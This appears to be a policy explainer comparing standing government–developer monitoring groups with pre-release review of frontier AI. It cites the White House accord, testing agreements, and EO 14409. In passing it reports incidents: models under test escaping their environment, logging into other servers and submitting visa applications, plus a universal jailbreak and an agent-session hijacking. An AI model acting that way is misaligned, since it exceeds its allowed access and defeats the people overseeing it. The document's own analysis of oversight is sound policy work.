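# Standing government and developer working groups for monitoring high-risk AI over time

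## What a standing group is and how it differs from a one-time review

A standing group is a body with continuing membership in which government officials and AI developers regularly exchange information. Developers are the companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a group is mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main alternative is a pre-release review, a test or inspection that ends when the developer releases the model.

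Governments mostly began with one-time reviews. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observed that officials and civil society had put most of their effort into gathering information before release, and that the British and US AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release. A government can both review models before release and monitor them afterwards, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the two kinds of evaluation as one continuum. But expert staff, legal authority and the goodwill of companies are scarce, and the dispute is over where to use them.

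### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which often overlap. The developer first gathers and cleans data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months. In post-training, staff repeatedly adjust and test the resulting model until it meets their specifications. They then combine the model with filters, a chat window and links to other software. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updating the system.

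A pre-release review looks at the model late in development, when there is a nearly finished product to test. A standing group could start earlier. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers describe their current and upcoming training runs to government, including the computing power, data and training objectives. Officials with several months' notice of a large run could prepare tests for the abilities they expect it to produce.

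A developer's staff may use a model before any customer sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this internal use as a form of deployment, and one about which outsiders know especially little. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in March and the company submits a later version for review in June. The breakout is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits people have set for it. A review of the June version might not reveal it. A standing group that received incident reports all year could have learned of it in March, if the company chose or was required to report it.

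The one-time review happens at the next stage, testing. This timing is useful because the developer can still hold the model back. But testers have to guess how people will use the model, and how much danger they miss as a result is disputed.

On release day the review is over, and a different sort of evidence starts to build up. Post-release monitoring is the continuing collection of evidence about how a released model behaves and how people use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives it two purposes: to compare real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, and to find new risks. Stein and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds, and no single company necessarily holds them all:

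- Companies that host a model on their servers can see how heavily customers use it, and in which industries.
- Companies that build applications on top of a model, as the language-learning firm Duolingo did with OpenAI's GPT-4, can see what people do with it.
- Evidence of harm comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and statistics such as employment rates.

A group made up only of officials and model developers therefore starts with incomplete information, except where one company fills every role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The group has even less information about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Usage data is then spread among many small hosts, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

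Meanwhile, developers keep changing the product by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new data sources. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) warns that a system may perform differently once it gains a tool such as a web browser. A review completed in spring may therefore describe a version that customers no longer use by autumn. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, make even the release date hard to identify. They blur the boundaries between development, testing and operation, according to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

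*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen life-cycle stages, the last three of which are incident response and rollback (a return to an earlier version), retraining, and archival and decommissioning. A review that ended at release plays no part in these. A standing group could ask whether a fault is bad enough to justify a rollback, or which hospitals and utilities still depend on a model the developer is about to withdraw. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries on how their rules handle retirement, and gives its top mark only to rules that provide for data retention, model updates and the retirement of the system.

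### What counts as a standing group

The European Union has a working example of a standing group, the Signatory Taskforce for its Code of Practice. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments through which developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that signed the Code established the taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined and that the AI Office must convene the taskforce at least once a year.

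The taskforce has met more than once a year, so it is a standing group despite its name. Its third meeting dealt with forecasts of when models might reach higher levels of capability, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The fourth, on 17 July 2026, considered how information about real-world use could support monitoring after release, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Officially, the taskforce has the modest purpose of helping companies apply the Code consistently.

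Kolt and colleagues outline a more ambitious scheme, in which developers would report safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not). Near misses are a strong reason to have a private channel, because the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but no near misses when Kolt and colleagues wrote. Government would also receive commercially sensitive details of training and use. Other developers would see only the information about risks and safeguards, and only if they contributed their own. The officials receiving the reports would need good information security, technical competence, the authority to act and independence from the companies.

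Several other bodies resemble a standing group and can't be reliably told apart by name. One is the advisory board, which exists to give advice. US law defines such bodies in detail because Congress wanted to know who was influencing federal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* quotes the 1972 statute, which covers any committee, task force "or other similar group" that the government sets up or uses to obtain recommendations. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, add "working groups" to the list of names. GSA's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide from the agency that tracks these committees, gives three conditions: the group has members from outside the federal government, the government controls it, and it provides consensus advice. By that test, a meeting where each company hands over its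 own incident records is probably not an advisory committee, but it could become one if the same people drafted a joint recommendation.

A temporary task force has a deadline. The US Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the current official American term for advanced AI) adopted its charter in October 2026 and has 120 days to advise on the government's role, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches and other failures. This is ongoing work, because someone will have to respond to warnings after the 120 days end. Who will do so is undecided, though the Chinese-language article *The "AI Tsar" Has Been Chosen* (Bao, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the force's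 work may continue or pass to other agencies.

Where the law gives it the power, a regulator can demand documents, fine a company or take a product off the market without the company's agreement. An industry association, by contrast, belongs to companies, which choose what to share, and government may have no seat in it.

These bodies differ in who sits on them, what information they receive, how often they receive it, what they can order, and what they publish. The descriptions below cover the usual case.

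| Type of body | Who sits on it | What information it receives | How often | What it can order | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing group | Officials and developers, in continuing seats | Test results, incidents, near misses, usage data, plans | On a regular schedule, with urgent reports in between | Usually nothing, though a member agency may have powers of its own | Membership, rules and summaries, with company details kept back |
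| Advisory board | Outside experts and affected parties | Briefings and evidence on the topics it studies | A few meetings a year | Nothing | Recommendations |
| Temporary task force | Mostly officials | Whatever it gathers for its report | Often, until the deadline | Usually nothing | A final report |
| Regulator | Officials | Whatever the law obliges companies to supply, plus inspection findings | Continuously | Corrections, fines, withdrawal of a product | Rules, decisions, some safety data |
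| Industry association | Companies | Whatever members agree to share | As members decide | Nothing beyond its own membership terms | Guidance and shared standards |

One organisation can appear in two rows. The EU's AI Office, for example, helps enforce the AI Act and also chairs the Signatory Taskforce. Much of the debate starts with how the columns affect one another. Companies may share less with a body that can punish them, but what they share may change nothing if the body lacks that power.

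### Four views and the questions that divide them

Supporters of voluntary partnership want officials and developers to share tests and warnings by agreement, in the spirit of the White House accord. The six companies that signed the accord have now set dates for hiring outside auditors and forming safety teams, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Supporters of review before release want the government to use its limited expertise to examine models while developers can still withhold dangerous ones. Supporters of legal duties want a regulator that can require reports for as long as a model is in use and can act on what it learns. Supporters of industry-run oversight say developers know the technology best and should set and police their own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to do this through a new body modelled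 on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

Real proposals mix these. A body like FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require collaboration with government.

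The four views depend on three questions of fact. The first is how much danger appears only after approval. If good tests catch nearly all of it beforehand, a standing group adds little besides cost, and the case for concentrating on review before release is strong. If they miss a great deal, someone has to keep monitoring AI systems after they are approved.

Voluntary partnership and industry-run oversight both depend on firms reporting their failures candidly. Stein and colleagues caution that voluntary cooperation rests on goodwill, and that the companies that tell government the most may not be typical. A legal duty to report also covers reluctant companies, but it can lead companies to report only the minimum. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that reporting a failure promptly will reduce or remove the penalty for it.

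A standing group seems vulnerable to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, because the same officials meet the same companies year after year, often in private. Stein and colleagues note that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety can arise where governments have offered companies full confidentiality for monitoring after release. A regulator that depends on the industry for expertise runs a similar risk.

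### Why medicines, aviation and nuclear power

AI oversight is too new to settle these questions from its own record. Three older industries have decades of experience, and each bears most directly on one of the questions. Medicines go through formal trials before approval and monitoring afterwards, so researchers can count what the trials missed. The US Food and Drug Administration can respond by requiring a new warning label or, in the extreme case, removing the drug. Aviation has long used reporting systems that protect the person who reports. In nuclear power, a few operators run very complex plants, and inspectors have to work close to the people they inspect.

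These records are mixed, and setting up a body to receive reports is evidently easier than making it effective. Stein and Dunlop report that accident investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

The main limit of the comparison is that AI models change within months. A drug has the same active ingredient ten years after approval, an airliner design can stay in service for decades, and a reactor can run for even longer, so evidence about them stays useful while officials collect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly, evidence about their effects takes time to gather, and policymakers risk acting either too early or too late.

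It is hard to say whether AI's rapid change makes continuing oversight more or less valuable than the record of medicines would suggest. It may be more valuable because a review goes out of date sooner. But a monitoring system that needs three years to confirm a side effect would confirm an AI model's fault long after the developer had replaced the model. Detection rates and timescales for drugs are therefore not a reliable guide to those for AI. The evidence about how people behave probably applies better, because how often the product changes has little to do with whether an engineer admits a mistake when she fears punishment, or whether an inspector goes easy on a company he hopes to join.

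## The case for voluntary partnership between government and developers

Britain and two US administrations of opposite parties have chosen voluntary partnership with developers. Supporters of this approach point out that developers hold most of the knowledge about their models, which few people dispute. Developers train the models, run them on their own servers and employ most of the people who can interpret an odd test result. An official who seized a model's weights with a court order would have a huge file of numbers and no quick way to learn what the model could do. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

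In return, governments can offer companies the expertise of their specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, some of whom work with secrets that no company may see. When Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test its models, its co-founder Jack Clark said the company would draw on the institute's wide expertise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). Chris Fall, who directs the institute under its later name, said working with companies would "help us scale our work in the public interest", MeriTalk reported.

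Supporters also argue that law moves more slowly than the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has moved much faster, with its last deadline so far about four months after the signing. But some of the delay in Washington is political. Johnson also blamed "elusive" consensus, and Duball notes that Trump opposes federal legislation. The accord was quick partly because it left difficult definitions for later.

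The third argument is that companies will report more, and sooner, if officials treat a report as a shared problem rather than an admission. A company that tells officials its model broke into someone else's server creates a document that a prosecutor or plaintiff might use. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A lawyer at either company would probably advise saying as little as possible to a regulator.

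This argument is weaker than it looks, at least for existing arrangements. A voluntary report is not automatically protected. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce its internal records, regardless of what it has told the government. Protection would have to come from a safe harbour, and none of the commitments in the White House accord provides one.

### Testing agreements with the US centre

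The US AI Safety Institute signed the first formal agreements in August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding that sets the terms on which the institute receives major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. They do give the institute access to the models "prior to and following" public release.

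On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement focused mainly on testing before release and security research, but the new agreements also allow assessment after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

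Government testers can question a released model through an ordinary account, but under the May agreements, developers may also give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens will do badly on a test of biological knowledge because it declines to answer. Once the developer removes the refusals, testers can measure the model's knowledge, and therefore what a criminal could learn by getting past the safeguards. An agreement that continues after release lets testers repeat the measurement when the developer changes the product.

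OpenAI has described one case where this continuity helped. In July 2025 the US centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The centre's staff learned how the system was built and kept testing it after release. They found two new security flaws. An attacker could have combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent to take over its session and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

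This is good evidence that voluntary testing can find faults that a capable company has missed, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. The account is OpenAI's own, and a company has much more reason to publicize a flaw it fixed in a day than a warning it ignored.

The agreements also fall short of a standing group because each is a separate arrangement between the centre and one developer. Anthropic, for example, doesn't learn through its memorandum what testers found in a Google model. The centre's staff can compare results across companies, but they would need each company's permission, or considerable discretion, to pass on a lesson. Coverage is also uneven, since Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the White House accord, appear in neither announcement.

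### Britain's institute and the cybersecurity clearinghouse

Britain has relied on cooperation for longer. Its government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a research body inside a government department. It cannot license a model or block a release, so it depends on developers to give its staff access.

Several developers have worked repeatedly with government testers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had been testing its safeguards against biological misuse since May and had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports. The same month, Anthropic described giving British and American government testers access to its systems at several stages of development. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards that works for many forbidden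 requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because patching that one method would have left related methods open. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to joint research with the UK institute, including on how to monitor the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers.

These relationships are closer to a standing group than a single test is, because the testers know more about the system each time they return. They are also easy to end, since a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop sending models and the institute would have no power under British law to make it continue.

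A newer British-led initiative is much looser. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others endorsed ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Dumfries House Principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited the parties to meet. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the text. Such principles may influence what companies feel they ought to do, but they don't give officials test results or incident reports.

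In June 2026 the US government ordered a narrower form of sharing, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A clearinghouse collects warnings from many organisations and passes them to those who can act on them. The case for one is strong in software. If a company's AI model finds a flaw in a widely used program, every bank and hospital that runs the program has the same flaw, and the company usually can't repair it. A clearinghouse can tell the program's maintainers first and warn everyone else once a repair is ready.

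Companies should find it easy to report flaws in someone else's software, because doing so doesn't admit any fault of their own. For the same reason, a large number of these reports to a clearinghouse would be little evidence that developers will report misbehavior by their own models.

An executive order issued the same month invited developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

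### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Later announcements list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their own language.

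The companies made four commitments:

1. They will run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
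3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company deals with the problems.

If a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to another company's server, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have checked that the alarm works, and should now confirm that engineers have closed the gap. The auditor might stage a similar escape to see whether the alarm sounds again. The board committee hears about the incident from several sources, which makes it harder for one embarrassed manager to hide it. Listed companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed testing incidents of this general kind before they signed.

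Every step in that sequence takes place within the company or between the company and an auditor it has hired. None of the four commitments requires companies to send findings to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, and this part of the accord most resembles a standing group. But the companies mainly promised to govern themselves, and officials have had to arrange the exchange of information separately.

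The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he also stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

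Outside the companies, people who distrust regulation welcomed the framework most warmly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained unanswered.

One of those questions was when anything had to happen, since the accord contained no dates. Officials and the six companies met on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some:

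- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. The companies will also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

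The dates make the accord much easier to check, but they mostly concern preparations. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, observed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and have no findings until the following autumn. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that officials have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, and that there is no deadline for the controls to be fully working.

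The wording is also weakest on compliance review, where an outside check would matter most. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board meeting that reviews their compliance.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may help explain why the administration is comfortable with a scheme built on auditors and board committees. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal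 government's personnel office. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are to consult consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

The Force took its first official step before it had a charter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the step was prompted by an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning was strongly worded for a partnership, and the Force had no penalty of its own to back it up.

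The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day term. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI task force starts work*.

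Two parts of the Force's work matter most for continuing oversight. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is designing the channel developers will use to report failures. That channel would give officials the flow of information that the accord lacks. Its design matters because companies will want to know who can read a report, whether prosecutors can, and whether a near miss counts.

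Faisal reports that contact between the Force and the six companies now runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. This lets officials hold one conversation instead of six, and it also lets the companies agree on a position before the government hears from any of them. Michael's system for urgent warnings will probably need a direct line, because it would work badly if each warning had to pass through an association of the reporting company's competitors.

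The Force's 120 days end on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last agreed deadline. Its members will have little time to check whether the board committees met, and the first audits may well arrive after the Force disbands. Nobody has decided whether a permanent body will follow. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If an existing agency takes over instead, the testing centre at NIST is an obvious candidate, since it already has agreements with several of the companies and the government has named it as industry's main point of contact for testing.

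### What holds a company to its word

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a developer can leave or delay without penalty. If Meta had no auditor by New Year's Day, it would pay no fine and could still release models. If OpenAI withdrew from its memorandum, the US centre could only complain. The objection has some historical support. Seven companies promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would have outside experts test their models before release, and three years later a different administration was asking for external checks again.

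Competition makes the problem worse. A company that delays a launch to fix a fault bears the whole cost, while rivals that may have skipped the check gain customers. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. A voluntary agreement could in principle slow all developers at once, but only if they all join, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

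Supporters reply that companies face plenty of pressure without a statute, most immediately from concern for their reputations. The six companies made their promises in public, beside the president, and the December dates give journalists and investors something definite to ask about. A company that sells to banks and hospitals, or is about to offer shares to the public, would not want to have to explain why it is the only one without an auditor.

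Government contracts also put pressure on developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which later joined the accord. Michael, who is designing the reporting channel, is also a senior Pentagon official. But the accord does not make any contract depend on compliance, and the companies earn much more elsewhere. A large customer can also use its influence for purposes unrelated to safety.

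OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024, when, as Reuters noted, California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, but the agreements survived both the veto and a change of president. The companies evidently had reasons to continue besides the threat of that bill. Perhaps expert testing is useful to them, or perhaps the agreements required little that they minded giving.

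The threat of federal legislation is now rather faint, with Congress at an impasse and the president opposed. Existing law may matter more. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance that prosecutors will use to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, monitoring of real-time effects and independent testing, which overlap heavily with the accord. Prosecutors generally treat a company with a serious compliance programme more leniently if something goes wrong, so a developer that ignored the accord might fare worse in court. The guidance gives developers a legal reason to do some of what they have promised voluntarily, but it doesn't oblige anyone to tell the Force about a failure.

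These pressures work best on things that outsiders can see. In January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be news. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a company promptly told officials about a model that escaped its test environment, or played down what the model did. A company that left the accord would attract attention at once, but one that stayed and reported less than it knew could go unnoticed for years, with no harm to its reputation or contracts.

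## The case for concentrating on review before release

Pre-release review lets officials test a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's account of it. This is a large part of its appeal to anyone who doubts that companies will report their failures candidly. Supporters of this approach would use most of the government's limited expertise in the last weeks before launch.

### Why the weeks before launch matter most

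A developer that learns of a serious fault before launch can usually delay the release and fix it, while withdrawing a model after launch also hurts every customer who has come to depend on it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and filters meant to stop people from using them. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

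The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the filters. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The danger may therefore have been slight, but the recall caused considerable disruption, most of which a fix in May would have prevented.

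The episode also shows that officials can have great influence over a model after launch, at least if it runs on its developer's servers. But they had to improvise an emergency ban, which is much cruder than a planned review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

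The best argument for review before release applies mainly to open-weight models, because release is the last chance to act on them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Open-weight models should therefore be reviewed first, but the testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

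A single check also has a clear end, so the developer knows when to expect an answer. Ideally it has a clear owner too, so if the testers miss something obvious, everyone knows who was responsible. Responsibility for monitoring is harder to assign. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked who should remedy incidents and who could act if monitoring did find something. A standing group with a dozen members can easily leave such questions unanswered for years.

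Few people can judge whether a model could help someone break into a power grid, and governments compete with AI companies to hire them. An official who spends a week reading incident summaries can't spend that week testing the next model. If the most capable new models pose most of the danger, it makes sense to assign the best testers to them first.

### How Executive Order 14409 arranges early access

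Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a scheme for early access to powerful models.

The agencies' first task was to build classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to choose the level of ability at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can't train a model to pass secret tests, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they also may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition.

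The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, though a short review leaves little time for an extra check.

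Once a model qualifies, its developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This access period therefore ends when the first outside organisations receive the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also calls for protections for the developer's trade secrets and against leaks by insiders.

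The agencies met their August deadline, but the White House kept the resulting framework secret, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. People who had seen or heard about it told Axios that officials would store models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. They also said officials from several agencies would share the review, so responsibility for it is less clear than the order suggests. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, but a developer that learns of a deep fault that late has little time to repair it without missing its launch date.

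The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. These partners receive the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. A bank might use it to search its payment software for flaws. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, and early access to the best model is commercially valuable, so a company left out could reasonably ask why. Liu wants NIST to publish the qualifications.

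Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. A developer can decline to take part. It can also take part, be told that its model is very good at hacking into hospitals, and still release it the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the scheme: major developers might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

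This weakens the claim that government has most influence before launch. A review gives officials knowledge, but the power to act on it has to come from elsewhere. In practice they may have that power, since the Fable 5 ban came ten days after Trump signed the order and any developer could see that an unwelcome surprise might lead to a ban. Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary scheme could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet if many of them take part. After the ban, Anthropic itself argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

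### What a clean test can establish

If the developer does cooperate and testers find nothing wrong, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they tried.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one run, and let n be the number of runs. The probability that one run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a perfect record becomes less and less likely, and statisticians usually stop believing in such luck when its probability falls below 5%. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record therefore satisfies

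(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Other confidence levels only change the 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, uses the same formula to calculate that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

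Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/10,000, or 0.0003. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of runs to estimate how many failures will occur in use. If customers run the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.0003 means 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass such a test 37% of the time. With the same traffic, that model would fail about 1,000 times a day.

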